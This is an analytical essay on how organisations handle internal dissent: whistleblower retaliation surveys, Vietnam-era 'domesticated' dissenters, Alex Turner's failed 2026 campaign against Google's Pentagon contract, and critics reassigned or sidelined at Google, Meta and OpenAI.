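These employees were not a random sample. Each was publicly known and had exposed a fraud that was, with few exceptions, large enough to end in a settlement of at least $3 million. In 45% of the cases that employees brought to light, the employee stayed unidentified to avoid the consequences. If none of those unidentified employees suffered any harm, the share harmed among all employees who exposed a fraud would be about 45% rather than 82%. The data also exclude employees who told a manager about a problem that the company then quietly fixed.

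The 82% also combines outcomes ranging from dismissal to a change in duties, and it relies on the employees' own allegations. It shows that people who publicly expose a major fraud usually say they suffered for it, but it doesn't measure how likely an employee who raises a concern is to lose their job.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking ordinary employees, most of whom have never been in the news. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) cites the 2011 edition of a long-running US survey, in which 45% of workers had observed wrongdoing. Of those, 65% had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation, up from about 15% in 2009. This means around 6% of all workers had reported wrongdoing and felt punished for it.

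The American retaliation rate then appeared to double, from 22% in 2013 to 44% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Managers may have become more vindictive, but some of the increase may also come from the organisation's 2017 revision of its US and global surveys. In its 2023 survey of more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, the same as in 2020, according to Jaclyn Jaeger.

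The 2023 survey's 46% retaliation rate is so high that it is hard to interpret. Since 65% of employees had observed misconduct and 72% of those had reported it, more than a fifth of all employees must have felt that someone had retaliated against them. EY's 2024 *Global Integrity Report* gives a lower figure, although its question seems broader. It found that 16% of employees and four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation for a report or seen someone else suffer for one. The two surveys covered different people and worded their questions differently, so it would be unwise to rely on either number alone.

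The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *2021 ECI GBES State of Ethics Compliance in Workplace* (2021) states that the survey measures retaliation as employees perceive it. Employees may mistake a bad shift or a cancelled project for retaliation over a report their manager had forgotten. They may also miss real retaliation, such as a manager taking their name off a promotion list without their knowledge.

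Surveys of people who spoke up also leave out those who kept quiet because they feared retaliation. In 2011, 46% of workers who saw wrongdoing but didn't report it gave this fear as a reason. If their fears were justified, the risk of retaliation is higher than the rate among those who did report suggests. More recent surveys give little sign that employees have become more confident about speaking up. VCU's *“Snitches Get Stitches,” and Other Barriers to Speak-up Culture* reported that only 8% of more than 75,000 employees said they worked in a culture where people speak up.

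Dey and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what later happens to whistleblowers. They identified about 1,600 employees from more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. They then traced what became of up to 1,168 of these employees.

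According to the lawsuits, most companies ignored the problem when the employee raised it. The company tried to cover it up in 10% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. More than a third of the employees said their employer had fired them. Employees were harassed in about 16% of cases, threatened in 10% and demoted in 6%. Only 21% of the employees reported no retaliation.

The other 79% reported retaliation, close to the 82% in the much smaller sample. Both samples consist of people whose disputes had become very serious, and someone who has just been fired has more reason to sue than someone whose employer listened. The four commonly cited figures differ mainly because they describe different groups.

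| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as harm | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | Dismissal, resignation under duress, significantly altered duties | 82% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | Any retaliation they described, including threats and harassment | 79% |
| CFA Institute | US workers who reported wrongdoing, 2011 | Whatever the worker regarded as retaliation | 22% |
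| Jaeger | Workers in 42 countries who reported misconduct, 2023 | Whatever the worker regarded as retaliation | 46% |

The long-run outcomes were less bleak than the retaliation figures suggest. Dey and colleagues found career histories for 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, they had a new job within about a year. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry. Around eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as their job at the accused company. These figures may be too optimistic, since people whose careers have collapsed are less likely to keep an online profile up to date.

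The researchers compared each whistleblower's income with that of someone of the same gender and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The losses were mainly among rank-and-file employees. Whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property in the short term, but the researchers found no increase in bankruptcies and no meaningful difference in divorces.

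The researchers couldn't see anyone's salary, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. This measure would miss a large pay cut if the whistleblower stayed in the same house, and would show a loss if they moved to a cheaper area for other reasons. The true losses could be considerably larger than 8.6%.

Whistleblowers could also expect about $140,000 on average from their share of the recovered money. Someone losing $6,500 a year in income would take more than 21 years to lose that much. But payments vary widely. In the much larger cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, successful whistleblowers collected an average of $46.7 million each, while people whose lawsuits fail may get nothing.

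### What carries over to AI researchers

Managers at AI companies probably also tend to feel threatened when employees challenge them. Studies have found this reaction among restaurant managers, MBA students in China and American adults playing a role, and nothing about AI executives suggests that they are immune. The harm to the employee may differ, however. The managers in these experiments lost nothing if an offended employee quit, and a restaurant chain can usually hire another worker. A research director who feels just as threatened by a specialist who is hard to replace has good reason to hide it.

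Seniority may also protect some AI researchers. In an experiment the University of Notre Dame described in 2019, Charlice Hurst and colleagues showed 55 leaders pairs of messages that seemed to come from two of their own employees. The leaders divided 100 points between the messages according to how much each interested them. They were more open to concerns from higher-ranking employees, even those they had no strong relationship with. A well-known scientist may therefore get a hearing that a junior tester with the same evidence doesn't. In a related experiment with 214 employees, those on good terms with their manager were less likely to raise a concern about risk, perhaps because they didn't want to spoil the relationship.

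Most objections to an AI company's plans are the kind that managers receive badly. A safety researcher who opposes a launch is giving a warning, often about a plan that an executive has personally backed, and sometimes in front of colleagues or over a manager's head. Most of the favorable findings come from research on promotive suggestions, which has little bearing on such warnings and is more relevant to an engineer who proposes a cheaper way to test a model.

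A safety team's warnings should seem less disloyal because finding problems is its job, but they may also earn less credit. The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2022) reports that in a field study and an experiment with nearly 1,000 professionals in the United States and India, managers who asked for more input were less likely to reward employees for giving it. Pointing out a flaw shows less initiative when a manager has asked for input. Managers could therefore see a safety tester who prevented several bad launches as only doing the job.

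The whistleblower statistics apply less well to AI companies, because they concern fraud and other misconduct, whereas many disputes at AI companies are about lawful decisions, such as how much testing is enough or whether to accept a military contract. A researcher who objects to a reckless but legal launch can't claim a share of recovered money and may have less legal protection. But managers have less reason to fear such an objection, because it doesn't accuse anyone of a crime.

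The finding that losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees is mildly encouraging for researchers with many outside offers, who should be able to find another job faster than most of the people in the court records did. But they can also lose far more if they have unvested shares. If a researcher forfeited $1 million in shares by leaving early, for example, that would equal more than 150 years of the $6,500 annual loss, and it might not show up in a study based on neighbourhood incomes.

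Most of these studies also measured outcomes that matter less in an AI laboratory than elsewhere, such as ratings, promotions and dismissals. Smith and colleagues came closest to measuring sidelining when they asked how much power leaders would hand over, but they didn't study access to computing power, unreleased models or launch reviews. A researcher could lose all the chips for a project while keeping an excellent rating and a very high salary, and most of these methods would not detect the harm.

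## Listening to critics without changing the decision

An organisation can give its critics a polite hearing, keep them in good jobs and invite them to meetings, and still do what it had planned. In a survey of retaliation, these critics would appear well treated. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw this happen to officials who doubted the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) he called it the "domestication of dissenters".

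### Official doubters in Washington

Thomson thought domestication satisfied dissenters' wish to stay in the group and everyone else's wish for a clear conscience. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to make his case from time to time, then escalated anyway. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson admitted that he was flattered when his own White House boss called him his "favorite dove."

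A role like Ball's makes objections easier to discount. Colleagues know in advance what the devil's advocate will argue, so they learn little from hearing it again, and they can attribute his objections to the role even if he believes them.

But Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or had left earlier than he did, in the autumn of 1966. If Ball's objections delayed a bombing campaign by two months or kept it smaller, an observer would still see only that the war escalated, so Thomson had no way to measure such an effect.

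The government also put its doubters to work on public relations, because they were the best people to calm other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days drafting replies to prominent critics, writing conciliatory lines for speeches and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. The doubters had orders to keep these critics away from busy policy-makers, few of whom had doubts. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

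Assigning the officials to meet delegations comes close to sidelining them, since it took time away from their policy work. But they kept their rank, and their bosses had a plausible reason for choosing them. An AI company could similarly send a worried safety researcher to conferences to explain its safety policy.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate can replace someone who really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a member who only played the part. People who heard a devil's advocate also tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. The discussions were short and the participants had little at stake, so the results may not apply to a cabinet or a company. They also don't settle Ball's case, because he was a sincere dissenter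 whose colleagues then assigned him the role of devil's advocate.

### The effectiveness trap

Thomson also tried to explain why people with doubts said so little. An official's most important asset, he argued, was "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made others listen. Officials protected it by giving way on the current issue so they could be effective on later ones. Even rich and famous men whose place in history was secure kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power.

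Keeping quiet to preserve influence makes sense only if the official eventually uses that influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks an objection has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 100, which makes it worth 10. Objecting would also use up influence that she values at 15, so she keeps quiet. The next year, she faces another issue with the same numbers and keeps quiet again. If she never uses her influence, it was worth nothing, and she should have objected the first time.

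Waiting can still be sensible if a later decision will probably matter more or be easier to change. An official who can say in advance which decision she would fight is less likely to be in the trap.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

In 2018, some leaders at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who by 2026 was Google's chief scientist. In 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, tried to hold them to the pledge. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes in detail how he failed.

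Turner's first objection concerned immigration enforcement. In January, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He doubted that a mass protest would work. He thought Google could withstand losing 100 research engineers but not a few stars, and perhaps not even Dean alone. But a coalition of senior staff would be easy to break up. Google could offer them retention bonuses of $15 million, and once a few had accepted, the others would stop believing that leaving could change anything.

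On February 9 Turner contacted Dean, who suggested emailing Hassabis, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian. Turner emailed all three, asking Google to stop working with the department. None of them replied. The email did not mention the Pentagon, so their silence is not evidence of how they treated objections to the military contract Google signed later.

Later that month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use." Turner feared that Google would agree, and began posting warnings in DeepMind's internal discussion channel. More than 125 people reacted to one with a heart, and he approached them privately. Within a day or two he and a few friends had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his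 power to stop such a deal.

Many of the petitioners opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but they had already limited their demand to protection for Americans, "to increase the probability of achieving our request". Turner came to regret this. The concession resembles the effectiveness trap, except that the petitioners gave up only part of their current demand.

Dean did take a public stand in March. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic sued, he signed an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) in support of Anthropic. Turner had asked him to sign, and had also recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind.

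Turner then used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts. It would have barred the use of Google's AI in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control, or to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. A seven-member body of senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, would have advised on contracts. Google could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose that to its AI staff in a yearly report. On March 17 Turner had lunch with Dean and suggested that he lead the body. Dean did not take up the idea.

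On April 1 Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Neither answered. When he reminded them, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. Turner went back to the senior staff and pointed out that the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July 8 to accept the new terms. He asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they again did not reply.

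Turner wrote in this account that they never evaluated the proposal. In a shorter version, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he wrote more precisely that junior staff did an initial review and the senior staff never got back to him.

At the end of April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified military work. Google signed its contract with the Pentagon the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The press reported the deal on April 27, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night. Under the contract, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", but they "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, considers that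 restriction unenforceable. Google also has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters on request.

Turner left Google on June 9 without another job. He reports no reprisal, although Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted his public criticism of the contract in April and he was still criticising Hassabis in the internal channel on his last day. He might not know about a lost promotion, but someone this angry with his former employer would probably have mentioned a demotion or a cancelled project. Google therefore seems to have ignored him without punishing him.

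### What others confirm and what Google replies

News organisations reported separately on the petition, the brief, the staff letter and the contract, but the account of Turner's private exchanges depends on his word. In the pages he cites, nobody else describes his lunch with Dean, the three executives' failure to reply or the policy staff's conduct, although he published the text of his email and a generic version of the proposal. He left out most of what others told him in private, and warned readers to weigh his descriptions accordingly.

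Other employees' accounts broadly support his. According to The Next Web, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes an unnamed DeepMind researcher who complained that Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. The closest it came was an internal memo about "responsible AI" and military partnerships, which did not explicitly mention the agreement.

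A spokesperson for Google's public-sector business defended the contract as an extension of a November agreement, and said Google still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In October 2026, after more resignations, Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reported that Google also pointed to its dedicated channels for employees' concerns and its strict policies against retaliation.

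All of that could be true, and so could Turner's account. A safe channel and a ban on retaliation protect the employee who objects, but they do not require anyone to make a decision about the objection.

Hassabis had defended military work before Turner's campaign began. Google had promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 not to use its technology for military purposes, and an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. He answered that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added, saying they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles that no longer ruled out weapons and surveillance. He argues that a rule that only requires weighing benefits against harms cannot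 stop people from talking themselves into exceptions.

Turner's criticism of Dean relies on a guess that Dean never threatened to resign. Turner reasons that if Dean had, Google would have insisted on at least some binding limits. But Dean may have threatened to resign without changing the decision. Pichai had just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms, and may have feared similar punishment more than losing his chief scientist.

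Dean left in August 2026 to found a company with three colleagues. Turner quotes a report that Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, so Turner was probably right that Google badly wanted Dean to stay. However, Dean's departure is weak evidence about the contract. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean indicated he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries than a public company allows. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but he acknowledges that no public information links it to the Pentagon.

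Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day and became chairman. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected.

### Signs that the dissent had some effect

Turner quotes a March 18 news report in which two people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after the staff protest over Project Maven. A former official added that the Google signatures on the amicus brief had increased concerns that the company might back out again.

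Turner reasonably claims part of the credit, since he recruited many of the signatories. But Google signed less than six weeks later, on terms that looked weaker than OpenAI's. The hesitation may have delayed the contract. It could also have made Google more eager to prove itself reliable by accepting looser terms, although there is no direct evidence for either effect.

Google had also pulled out of a Pentagon contest in February, after submitting one of the successful proposals. The contest offered $100 million in prizes for technology to control autonomous drone swarms by voice. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Someone in the company could evidently still stop a military project on ethical grounds.

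Google withdrew on February 11, about two weeks before the petition, when Turner had only just contacted Dean about immigration enforcement, so his campaign against the Pentagon deal did not cause the withdrawal. The case also shows why a general contract is harder to stop than one for a drone swarm, whose purpose is clear to reviewers. They cannot weigh the harms of "any lawful government purpose" if nobody tells them what the purposes are.

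A better hearing for Turner's proposal might not have changed the contract either. He agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he hoped Google would then walk away and perhaps join Anthropic and OpenAI in a common position. The policy staff may have thought this unrealistic and seen no point in a long evaluation, but they could have told him so in one sentence.

### How delay works and what would interrupt it

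Several people can each act reasonably and still leave an objection unanswered until it is too late, without anyone planning the delay. Turner acknowledges that the policy staff may have been busy, or that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

**Referral.** Dean sent Turner to three chief executives, and Hassabis sent him to two policy staff, one of whom sent him to their subordinates. Each person could feel they had helped, but the last people he reached had no power to accept the proposal. A critic can ask at the start who will decide, and ask whoever refers them to take the matter back if no answer comes. Turner tried something similar by asking for a yes or no, but the staff lost nothing by ignoring him. They would have had more reason to answer if Google could not sign a military contract until a named person had accepted or rejected the objections to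 it in writing.

**No deadline.** The junior policy staff expected to need months, but the contract was only weeks away. A fixed date helps only if the critic knows when the company will decide, and Turner did not. It is safer to require that the company finish the review and answer the critic before anyone signs. Turner's proposal limited any delay caused by the review body to ten days. He included the limit to win over Google's cloud business, which would not want to lose sales, but it would also have forced the reviewers to reach a view quickly.

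**Reassurance.** Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that the leadership cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo explaining why he expected Google to give in, but as far as he could tell, it persuaded none of them. Thomson was given similar reassurance in January 1965, when he told one of the highest figures in the administration that he was worried about plans for air strikes. The man told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would soon take power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave, but the air strikes went ahead.

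Thomson thought this official was sincere, and the managers at Google may have been too. Sincere reassurance is harder to resist because pressing the point seems insulting. A critic can instead ask the manager for a promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a written policy or advance notice to staff if the position changes. A manager who is sure the company will not sign gives up little by agreeing, so a refusal suggests the manager is less confident than he or she sounded.

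Turner met the same problem outside Google. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, told a conference in Paris in February that his association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. The poll never took place. According to Turner, the association's interim director first said that it needed more time, then that it did not know which principle to cite, and eventually that Anthropic had already made its own statement. Turner accepts that people sometimes have to save their political capital. He argues that this could explain avoiding a public statement, but not ignoring his requests for a private introduction to decision-makers at Google.

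Once Google signed, critics who had been asking it to turn down a contract were asking it to break one, which would cost the company much more. Outsiders were also raising questions after the agreements were made. The Pentagon announced its agreements with AI companies on May 1, and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking the companies for details of the terms in July.

Staff would need to know about a contract before the company signs it. Their April letter asked Google to disclose its existing defence contracts in full and to set up a permanent ethics board, including employees, to evaluate future ones, according to Quartz (2026). Google could hardly describe a classified project to thousands of people, but it could tell a small board whose members had security clearance. The board would still need the power to delay a signature, or its members could end up like George Ball, whose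 advice was regularly sought and overruled.

A company can still agree to change a contract after signing it. After OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon led to staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nolan found that Google's contract had attracted less scrutiny, even inside the company, where some employees had not heard of the protest letter.

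A company can also outlast its critics. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, or about 5% of the staff, signed a letter against military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google dropped its public ban on weapons work in February 2025. By April 2026 a similar letter had three times as many signatures, though from across Google, and the company signed the Pentagon contract anyway. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped work in protest the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had called the contract's limits "meaningless weasel words", resigned the same month. Google loses something with each departure, but it also has fewer employees left to oppose the next contract.

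Some employees who stayed are seeking more lasting influence over such decisions. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. By August the two sides were still arguing about which employees the union would represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

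## Moving critics to other jobs and dissolving their teams

Google ignored Alex Turner but left him in his job. A company that moves a critic to another job or breaks up their team can keep everyone on full pay and truthfully say it fired nobody. In the worked example, moving the critic first and then refusing was less damaging to the company than conceding. A move made for ordinary reasons can reduce a critic's leverage as much as one meant to silence them.

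### How a move reduces leverage

Suppose the critic in that example runs the team that tests models before launch. The company would lose 30 if she left: 14 because she knows things about the tests that nobody has written down, 7 because some of her staff would follow her, 4 because launches would stall without her signature, and 5 because of bad publicity. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

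Giving a critic a new title does not reduce their leverage. A grander title could even increase the publicity if they resign, since newspapers take more notice when someone with "chief" in their title leaves.

Her new reporting line matters more. If she used to report to the chief executive and now reports to the head of research, her objections may reach the chief executive only if her new boss passes them on, and he may be responsible for the launch she wants to delay. She also hears about plans later, when they are harder to change.

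Once her staff report to someone else, they have less reason to leave with her, and the company's potential loss falls from 30 to 23. Giving a successor her authority to sign off lowers it to 19. She may still be welcome at launch meetings, but they can go ahead without her.

Her leverage falls most when she teaches her successor what she knows, which leaves only the 5 for publicity. A conscientious critic who writes excellent notes loses almost half her leverage this way. Because this is the only step that needs her cooperation, managers have good reason to present the move as an honour and to stay on friendly terms until the handover is finished.

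A critic who is moved to another job can rebuild her leverage if the new job gives her access to something else the company depends on. She might become as hard to replace as before after a year of work on training the company's main model, but probably not after a year of writing essays about the future, however good they are.

French and Japanese have terms for the extreme version of this, in which the employee has almost nothing to do. The French speak of putting someone "au placard", in the cupboard. In Japan, the *madogiwa-zoku*, or "window-seat tribe", are employees with a desk by the window and little work, though usually because the company no longer needs them rather than because they objected to something. None of the employees in the cases below were left without work.

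### Google in 2019 and 2021

In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees, about one in five, walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. They demanded that Google stop forcing employees to take such complaints to private arbitration. Google agreed within days, and in February 2019 it dropped forced arbitration altogether.

Two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, then said that Google had retaliated against them. Whittaker ran a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. She had also opposed Google's military work and joined a protest against a member of its new AI ethics board, which Google then dissolved. In April 2019 she told colleagues that executives wanted her to choose between AI Now and Google. The ACLU of Florida, whose national organisation was a partner of AI Now, published a sympathetic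 account of the two organisers' claims.

Google had let Whittaker do both jobs for more than a year, so it was reversing an earlier decision soon after she had helped win two public fights. AI Now's other founder, Kate Crawford, was a principal researcher at Microsoft and still held both positions, so at least one large technology company accepted this arrangement. But Crawford worked for a different employer and had not led a walkout there, so the comparison cannot show which of Whittaker's activities Google objected to.

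Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said that about two months after the walkout, her managers told her she would be demoted and lose half her staff. Google reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. The reversal suggests the company had no pressing need for the change, but it might also have dropped a justified demotion to avoid a lawsuit.

Google denied retaliating against either woman and said it often reassigns employees or reorganises teams as its needs change. It surely does, but that explanation would fit almost any reassignment. The organisers also collected more than 300 accounts of retaliation from colleagues who chose to come forward. Both women left within a few months, even though Stapleton had got her demotion reversed.

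Samy Bengio, a research director at Google Brain, kept his job but lost the Ethical AI team that reported to him. When Google forced out Timnit Gebru, one of the team's two leaders, in December 2020, he wrote publicly that he was stunned and that he stood by her. In February 2021 Google moved the team to a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, a vice-president. Bengio resigned in April and soon joined Apple.

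Google's reason was that it wanted to put its responsible AI work under one leader, which is consistent with Croak taking over other teams as well. But Bengio also lost the team he had defended. Google may have doubted that anyone could repair relations with the team while it reported to him. If so, his dissent would be part of the reason for the move without making it a punishment.

### Yann LeCun and a change of strategy at Meta

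Yann LeCun's disagreement with Meta was about research rather than ethics or safety. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. He had argued for years that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would not lead to human-level intelligence. He preferred to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

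In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invested heavily in language models. He created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of a data-labelling company. LeCun began reporting to Wang. In July Zuckerberg named another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of the new division, and said that LeCun's role as chief scientist of FAIR had not changed.

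On paper it hadn't. But the division now had a second chief scientist, who would guide the work that mattered most to Zuckerberg.

Retaliation is a poor explanation for this. LeCun had long held his opinions, and Zuckerberg reorganised all of Meta's AI work, not just LeCun's part, after the disappointing reception of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. When a company chooses one research strategy over another, people who favoured the rejected one usually lose resources, even if everyone still likes them. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company to pursue his own approach, and that Meta would be a partner.

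### Joshua Achiam and the Mission Alignment team

Joshua Achiam's case at OpenAI is harder to judge. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small policy nonprofit, accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. A sheriff's deputy had served him at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private communications about a California AI safety bill. Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said in a public response that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

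He was still loyal to OpenAI. In the same thread he wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and urged the company to engage productively on bills like California's. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard part of litigation and said Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit raised legitimate questions about the group's funding.

Four months later, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda's (2026) *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, and it remained unclear where the staff had gone.

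How much authority Achiam lost depends on what his team did. Panda described its purpose as keeping models safe and aligned with human values, whereas Platformer wrote that it promoted the company's mission. A team that promotes a mission may have had little decision-making power to lose. Achiam did lose most of his staff. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he named one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet, and said the two would study how AI will change the world, share their research and talk to outside experts. He had already co-written a paper on AI and international security. The announcement gave him no part in deciding which models to release.

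*Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* reports that during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, at which Achiam testified, he called the job "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". A senior employee testifying in his employer's trial was unlikely to complain about his title, but nothing suggests that he minded it.

Achiam announced his departure on July 8, less than six months into the role. 莊 reports in *OpenAI再失一名元老* that he gave no special reason, saying only that he had been thinking about it for a long time and that the moment felt right. As futurist he had worked closely on government regulation with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whom Calvin had singled out in October for claiming that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the California bill. Achiam may therefore have gained more influence over the policy work he had criticised, or he may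 have become useful in the same way as the doubters in Washington whom the government sent to talk to other doubters.

OpenAI did want a team working on the future, but it chose someone other than Achiam to lead it. Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) announced in June that one of the foundation's fellows would lead a new Strategic Futures team from July 6, to shape policy on advanced AI inside OpenAI. The team would report to the chief strategy officer, the post Kwon held when defending the subpoenas. OpenAI may have wanted someone who had not criticised it to do the work. It is equally possible that Achiam had already told his managers he was leaving, or that he preferred research to internal policy. One cannot confidently call this sidelining without knowing who proposed the futurist job, and when.

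### Three changes at OpenAI's Preparedness team

Between July 2024 and July 2026, three successive heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, moved to other work at the company. No public record shows that any of them had opposed a decision.

Aleksander Mądry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, was moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company. Altman said that Mądry would work on an important new research project and that the change would help unify OpenAI's safety work. Reasoning soon became central to OpenAI's models, so Mądry probably gained access to work the company valued highly. But he no longer ran the team that judged whether models were too dangerous.

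Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an anonymous former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, his move weakened safety work at OpenAI, even if it was good for him. But the remark comes from one person, and it is stronger evidence that the other safety roles were weak than of why he moved.

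His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the job for about eight months. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. He said he had been a manager since 2009, had not written code at work for 11 years, and was "back to building". The move sounds voluntary, and the detail about coding seems too personal to be a company's excuse. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing its new rules for severe risks and would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

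Candela left because he wanted to write code. OpenAI gave oversight to its Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread the rest of his work across several teams. Even a willing departure can give a company the chance to remove a post that future critics might have used.

OpenAI later revived the post of head of preparedness, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, but he held it for only about five months. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. The reason given was "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI then denied disbanding the team. It told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that it had research leaders for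 cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

OpenAI's statement and the newspaper's account differ more over the word "disbanded" than over the arrangement. The Next Web noted that both describe much the same division of work. Someone can still be in charge of each risk, and Jain can still compare them. But there no longer seems to be a separate leader whose whole job is to judge catastrophic risks together.

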